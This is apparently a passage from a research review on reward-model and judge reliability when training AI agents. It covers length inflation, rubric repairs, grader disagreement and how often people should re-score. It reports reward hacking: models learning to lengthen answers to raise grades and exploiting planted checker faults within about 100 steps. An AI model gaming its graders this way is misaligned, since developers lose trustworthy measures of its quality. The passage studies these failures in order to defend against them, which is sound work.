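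A model can also learn to raise its grades by writing longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with five judges. After training with one judge, 97% of the model's answers hit the 4,000-character limit, up from 4%. With another judge, a penalty for length cut the share of answers at the limit from 43% to 0.2% and slightly raised the score.

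Other remedies change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training. It also describes a method that leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. Neither method would do much to correct a judge that favours confident wording on every criterion.

Most of this evidence comes from single answers rather than long agent runs. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checkers used for agents but no studies of how those checkers' errors affect training. The risk may be greater in long runs because they give a judge more to overlook, but nobody has measured it.

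### When graders disagree about a training example

If three graders score an agent's reply to an angry customer 1, 3 and 5, a developer can average the scores, keep all three or drop the example.

Averaging uses every grade and makes sense if the graders' mistakes are unrelated. It works less well when one grader is better than the other or when they make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that models trained with one of two judges scored 0.296 and 0.338 on HealthBench, while training with the judges' average gave 0.307. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent ones.

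Dropping disputed grades avoids teaching the agent something that may be wrong. When Liu and colleagues neutralised the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges differed most, the benchmark score rose to 0.347. A version that also gave more weight to confident judgments reached 0.364. GPT-4o-mini was one of the judges in that version and also graded the benchmark, so some of the gain may come from the agent learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

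*RAR^2* (2026), by Tencent's Hunyuan team and university researchers, drops unreliable criteria instead of answers. The judge scores every attempt several times on each criterion. The method then estimates the reliability of the average verdict, much as Moore and colleagues did for several graders' scores of one handover call. It keeps a criterion only if that reliability is likely enough to be at least one half. On HealthBench, unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal. Removing them raised average scores on several benchmarks by 3.1 points for a small model and 3.7 for a larger one, compared with averaging the same number of verdicts and keeping every criterion.

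Dropping examples that graders disagree about often removes the hardest ones, which the agent may most need to learn from. A lone grader who objects may also be the only one who noticed the fault. *RAR^2* therefore lets developers protect criteria from being dropped if they matter for other reasons, such as safety. A stability filter also doesn't detect a judge that is consistently wrong. When the researchers made the judge always use its most likely wording, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%.

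Keeping the spread of scores makes sense when graders understand the evidence but value different things. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that pooling such judgments into one reward hides acceptable alternatives. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes labels that are demonstrably wrong and models the remaining disagreement as a probability for each quality level. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) predicts an average and a standard deviation, so a developer can distinguish the reply that scored 1, 3 and 5 from one that scored 3 three times. The developer could then lower the first reply's score if a strong objection matters more than strong approval. But the training algorithm described above still needs one number per attempt, so somebody has to decide how the spread should affect that number.

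The remedy depends on why the graders disagree, as it does when grades are used for measurement. A developer can correct a score if the grader missed a tool call, drop a vague criterion until someone rewrites it, and keep the differing scores if experienced graders still disagree about tone.

### How often people should re-score

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring wrong passes and wrong fails on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. This is a minimum, because in Wang and colleagues' experiments, models usually went from first exploiting a planted fault to using it widely within about 100 steps. A check at the end would come far too late.

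People can't supply the reward often enough to prevent this. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker on every tenth step largely rescued training that had stalled, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. They generated 256 answers per step for 500 steps. If each answer were an agent run that took half an hour to grade, grading every tenth step would take 6,400 hours.

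Nobody has established the best interval for human checks, but the experiments suggest a practical schedule. A panel of stronger judges can re-score a sample every 25 steps, as in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. People can re-score runs before training, then about every 50 steps until the pattern of errors looks stable, and again at the end. They should also re-score runs whenever the training judge's scores rise but the panel's don't, runs suddenly get longer, or the same phrase starts to appear in many runs. These signs matter more than the exact interval, since a larger learning rate can change an agent as much in 20 steps as a smaller one does in 100.

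The hidden reference transcripts that reveal drift in a judge won't detect this problem, because they come from older versions of the agent and don't contain its new habits, so each check needs fresh runs. With 100 rewarded runs, the share of bad ones has a standard error of at most five points, so a rise from 29% to 50% would be clear. People can save time by concentrating on criteria the agent has only recently begun to pass. They should also re-score some failed runs and count wrong passes and wrong fails separately, because errors that all go one way, like those in the 2019 IRS audit, are the ones an agent can learn to exploit.
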